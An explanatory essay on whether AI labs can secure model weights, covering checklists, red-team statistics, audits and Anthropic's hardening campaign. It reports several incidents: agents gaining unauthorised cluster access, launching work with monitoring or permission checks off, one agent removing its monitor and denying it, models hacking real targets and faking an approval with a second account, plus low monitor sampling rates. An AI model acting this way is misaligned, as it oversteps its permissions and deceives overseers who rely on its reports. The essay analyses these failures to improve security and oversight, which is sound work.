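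The harder problem is making sure that the AI doesn't have access it shouldn't. The agents in July got administrator access to a research cluster without anyone at OpenAI giving it to them. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new work with the monitoring turned off, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI plans to automatically shut down any kind of work that it can't show is properly monitored. Staff can also give an AI too much access, because it is more useful when it can reach more systems. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access.

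### How far alignment can replace these checks

An aligned model, meaning one that reliably acts as its developers intend, would make this much easier. It would report every escape route it found and admit when it had removed a monitor. It would still make mistakes, and an outsider might still fool it, but it would help people find and repair the damage. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" but also uses monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that monitoring can't replace alignment for long. If models keep trying to escape and keep getting better at it, a company that relies on catching the attempts will eventually miss one.

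There has been measurable progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulated attacks is also evidence of progress.

But GPT-6 Astra is also the model behind the agent that removed its monitor and denied doing so. Good average scores don't reliably predict rare failures, and one failure can be enough to lose the weights. In April, Anthropic found that fewer than two in a million of Mythos Preview's outputs involved dishonesty about getting round an obstacle or an attempt to make the workaround harder to notice. A company whose agents produce a million outputs a day could still see one or two cases daily. The figure includes only cases that Anthropic's automatic monitoring detected.

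Nobody can yet verify alignment well enough to settle whether an AI can be trusted with the defences it builds. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour as bad as Mythos 5's. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company, citing the security incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass every test it recognised.

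Anthropic's argument for trusting its models also gets weaker as they improve, so it is hardest to establish trust in the model that would be best at building defences. In April, the company thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to be hiding bad intentions, partly because the model wasn't good enough at keeping secrets to do so reliably. But it was less confident than it had been about earlier models, partly because Mythos Preview was more capable.

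This is a good reason to divide the work between models. The strongest model can search for flaws and write proofs, since people and programs can check the results. Jobs that require more trust, such as reviewing the strongest model's code, can go to an older model whose habits the staff know and which is less able to hide things from them. The older model will miss some things, and the gap in ability between the two will grow with each new generation unless the company learns to trust newer reviewers.

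## How to tell whether the weights are secure

Even after an AI has patched the software, written the approval gate and set up the monitors, and an older model has reviewed its work, the company still doesn't know whether a thief could get the weights. It can test a chatbot with questions that have known answers, but it can't find out whether a state's hackers would have got in if they had tried harder. So it has to rely on indirect evidence, any of which can make the weights look safer than they are: lists of installed controls, practice attacks, the opinions of outsiders, and the fact that it hasn't noticed a theft.

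### Control checklists

The SL3 framework, which RAND published in late August 2026, is a detailed checklist for protecting weights from organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted its 262 controls from a general NIST catalogue to address 31 attack vectors it considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a company starting from nothing could install the controls step by step in six to 12 months.

A checklist takes little effort and is good at exposing missing security measures, but it is much worse at showing whether the existing ones work. Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests in which they had been told there was no internet access, and anyone filling in a checklist would probably have recorded that there was none. Anthropic concluded that it had depended largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers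 to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed.

Counting controls doesn't help much either. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it used more than 100 controls, but one of those might cover five of RAND's 262, so the two totals can't be compared directly.

A list of controls can also stay the same while the security behind it changes. The controls that Anthropic highlighted in February 2026 include physical security keys for logging in, hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks even if the login is valid. Judging by the summary in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ten controls on the company's August list were practically the same, although it had run a major security campaign in between. Anthropic also redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six.

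### What 300 failed attacks prove

Practice attacks are better evidence because they test whether the controls work. Suppose a company hires people to try to steal its weights, and 300 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that comes to about 5%:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

If all 300 attempts fail, the company can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes.

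One percent sounds safe. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of a hundred real attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

| Failed test attacks | Upper bound on success per attempt | Upper bound on at least one success in 10 attempts | Upper bound on at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
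| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

These are the worst plausible rates given the test results, and the true rate could be zero. A hundred attempts against one company is also a lot, though RAND thought each of the top cyber powers could run more than 100 OC4-style operations a year across all its targets.

Nobody is going to run 300 realistic OC4 attacks, let alone 6,000. With 100 people working for a year on each, 300 would take 30,000 person-years and cost up to $3 billion. A company can instead attack one barrier at a time, which is far cheaper, and multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of getting past all of them. This works only if the barriers fail independently.

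The attempts also have to differ from one another. If the 300 attacks are ten ideas tried 30 times each, the company has run closer to ten tests than 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

### Weaker attackers and tireless ones

The calculation also holds only if the testers are as skilled as real attackers. If an attacker were five times as likely as the testers to succeed on each attempt, the 1% bound would rise to 5%, and at that rate a hundred attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

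Testers are probably weaker than a state in most ways. They work for weeks on a fixed budget, have to stay within the law and the company's limits, and are unlikely to use up a million-dollar zero-day on a drill. Their one advantage is that the company can give them documents and accounts that an outsider would have to steal. The METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors from the inside found several new weaknesses in three weeks, according to rud.is. It is hard to guess what a state could find with a thousand people and several years.

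Some evidence suggests that a company's own testing misses weaknesses that others find. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems much better at finding jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards) than the rest of Anthropic's testing. He doubted that even the institute came close to finding everything attackers could. Jailbreaking a model takes different skills from stealing one, but a company that treated its own failed jailbreak attempts as evidence of security would have been too confident.

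An AI model can attack an egress limit thousands of times and repeat the attacks after every software update, which is more than a human team could do. Anthropic already has its models attack its own sandboxes. But thousands of attempts by one model may include only a few different ideas, and the model might hide what it finds. It also can't bribe an engineer or drill into a chip, so its failure to break in is no evidence that those attacks would fail.

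AI attackers can also do real damage. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of those runs, models acted against real targets. In the worst case, as rud.is describes it, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake someone else's approval. An approval gate that counts accounts instead of people could be fooled the same way. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents and resumed them under stricter rules.

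### Outside audits

In September 2026 Amodei argued that evaluators embedded in AI companies could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether each company does what it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would address the main weakness of checklists, because auditors on site could test security measures themselves instead of relying on written assurances that they are in place.

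Auditors usually have difficulty getting enough access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the companies for letting evaluators in but thought they had not given them the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. Companies also have a real security reason to limit access to the defences around their weights, since every auditor who can inspect them is another insider whom a spy could bribe or whose laptop a spy could hack. A company can reduce that risk by having a few auditors work on its own machines, but then it controls much of what they see.

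Mowshowitz also asked who decides whether a company's risk assessment is good enough, since a company could probably game the assessment if it wanted to. Mathur describes Amodei's answer, a law requiring tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders and letting regulators block a company from training or using a model.

Until such a law exists, companies mostly choose what to disclose. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered his questions about the summer's break-ins. Among other things, he had asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach, one of the first things an auditor of weight security would want to know. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but hadn't done so for August's, according to Mowshowitz.

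Auditors also need security expertise, because someone who is very good at judging how an AI behaves may not know how a foreign intelligence service would get into a data centre.

### The absence of known thefts

A thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was, so nothing is missing afterwards. That makes a clean record weak evidence.

According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August Risk Report, an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. If the agent had copied something instead of deleting jobs, Anthropic might not have found out.

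Another incident took longer to detect. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several Claude models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they didn't get any weights. In a theft of weights, detecting the intrusion quickly matters more than responding quickly once it is detected.

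Some of Anthropic's monitoring also covered only a small sample. Its automatic monitors read just 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, the one in which the summer's hacking incidents took place. If a misbehaving model made 100 suspicious requests there and the monitor picked requests at random, the chance that it would read even one is

1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 18%

Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

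A clean record is strong evidence that the weights haven't been stolen only if the company would probably have noticed a theft. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen them. If the company would notice such a theft one time in ten, detecting nothing lowers that chance only to 18%. If it would notice nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. A company can estimate its detection rate by staging thefts, but the estimate will be too high if the testers are clumsier than real thieves.

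### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 comes from security assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who used to lead intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

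Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment. It called this a matter of national security on which companies and governments had to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities, ProtoThema reported.

Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August Risk Report, where it wrote that it didn't protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of zero-days, and didn't believe any other leading developer did either. The report describes the weights as protected to Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is on a different scale from RAND's despite the similar name. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes those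 more capable attackers. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so Anthropic's admission is better evidence than two anonymous sources.

Both ratings can be right, because a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates.

Anthropic also expects securing the weights to get harder, and gives three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. AI is improving faster than defences are. And as the company gets better at blocking other ways of copying its models, such as training a rival model on their answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

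The August report also revealed an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, but thieves can steal an unreleased model too. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still left states out of scope, even though a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. It is also getting harder to judge how much a thief would want such a model. According to Axios, Anthropic said its most concrete tests no longer show improvements.

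### Anthropic's year of hardening

Anthropic began its campaign in early April 2026, the month it held back Mythos Preview. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using AI agents on a scale that the old access rules couldn't handle, and the company kept adding new infrastructure.

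Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Even before language models existed, a good security consultant could have recommended much of what they did. For example, they set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to authenticate to each other, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights, and retired old configurations.

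Exit criteria are a sensible way to keep a project from ending when people lose interest, but meeting them shows only that the team finished what was on its list. Anthropic didn't say what its criteria were. It did say that the campaign had not covered the tests that it and outside organisations run on its models, which is where the break-ins it disclosed in July happened.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the main purpose was to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work before adding the hundred or so others. It has also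 set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones.

Delaying the start of training makes more sense than delaying the release. Weights are worth stealing before a model goes on sale, so defences put in place only at release may come months too late.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. But the blog's author believes the delay was real, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier pauses. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable,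 verifiable pacing", and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

The company has some of the world's best flaw-finding models, yet it needed 150 engineers and then a delay. One possible reason is that the models added work as well as doing it, because people had to handle their many findings. Another is that much of the job consists of decisions. Blocking all outgoing traffic takes one setting, but it presumably broke many programs, and someone had to decide which ones to exempt. Engineers who direct AI agents may also get so much done that moving them to security had become unusually worthwhile, in which case assigning 150 of them would be a sign of how much AI helps.

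The count of 18,000 fixed issues doesn't show how much time Anthropic's models saved. Without any AI, 150 engineers could have fixed them all in about six months if each issue took one person a working day, but would have needed more than two years if each took a week. To work out the time saved, readers would need Anthropic to publish how long the issues took and who or what fixed them.

The case is still decent evidence against the idea that a strong enough model could make security a few days' work. Anthropic had the models, a strong motive and direct control of its own systems, yet it chose to delay its next model less than seven months after the campaign began. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the work AI can't speed up determines how long the job takes. But Anthropic is only one company, and part of the delay was for alignment.

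Anthropic is also trying out a rule that could help its models secure themselves. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making AI more capable, but the model can work on security as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This gives the defences a head start, but only about as long as open-source maintainers took on average to fix one serious flaw.

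### Questions for any claim of success

A company will eventually announce that an AI has secured its own weights. Readers should ask which attacker the weights are secure against, who checked, and for how long.

A claim that the weights are secure needs to specify the class of attacker and the number of attempts. "Secure against criminal groups" is a respectable claim, but it doesn't establish security against China. The number of attempts matters because a system that would stop one operation by a state may not stop all of a hundred.

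Neither the AI that built the defences nor another copy of it should check them, and the company that wants to use the model shouldn't be the only checker. Testers also need to be nearly as skilled as the attacker the defences are meant to stop. If that attacker is a leading state, this probably means using government testers. Most of the public evidence for Anthropic's claim that its defences stop criminals comes from Anthropic itself.

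A security assessment starts to go out of date as soon as testing ends. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and the UK institute's hacking runs took place less than two weeks later. A useful security claim would include the date of the last tests and the period the claim covers. That period should be at least as long as the model will be worth stealing. The company should repeat the tests whenever it adds a data centre, trains a stronger model, or learns that someone has found a better way to compress weights.
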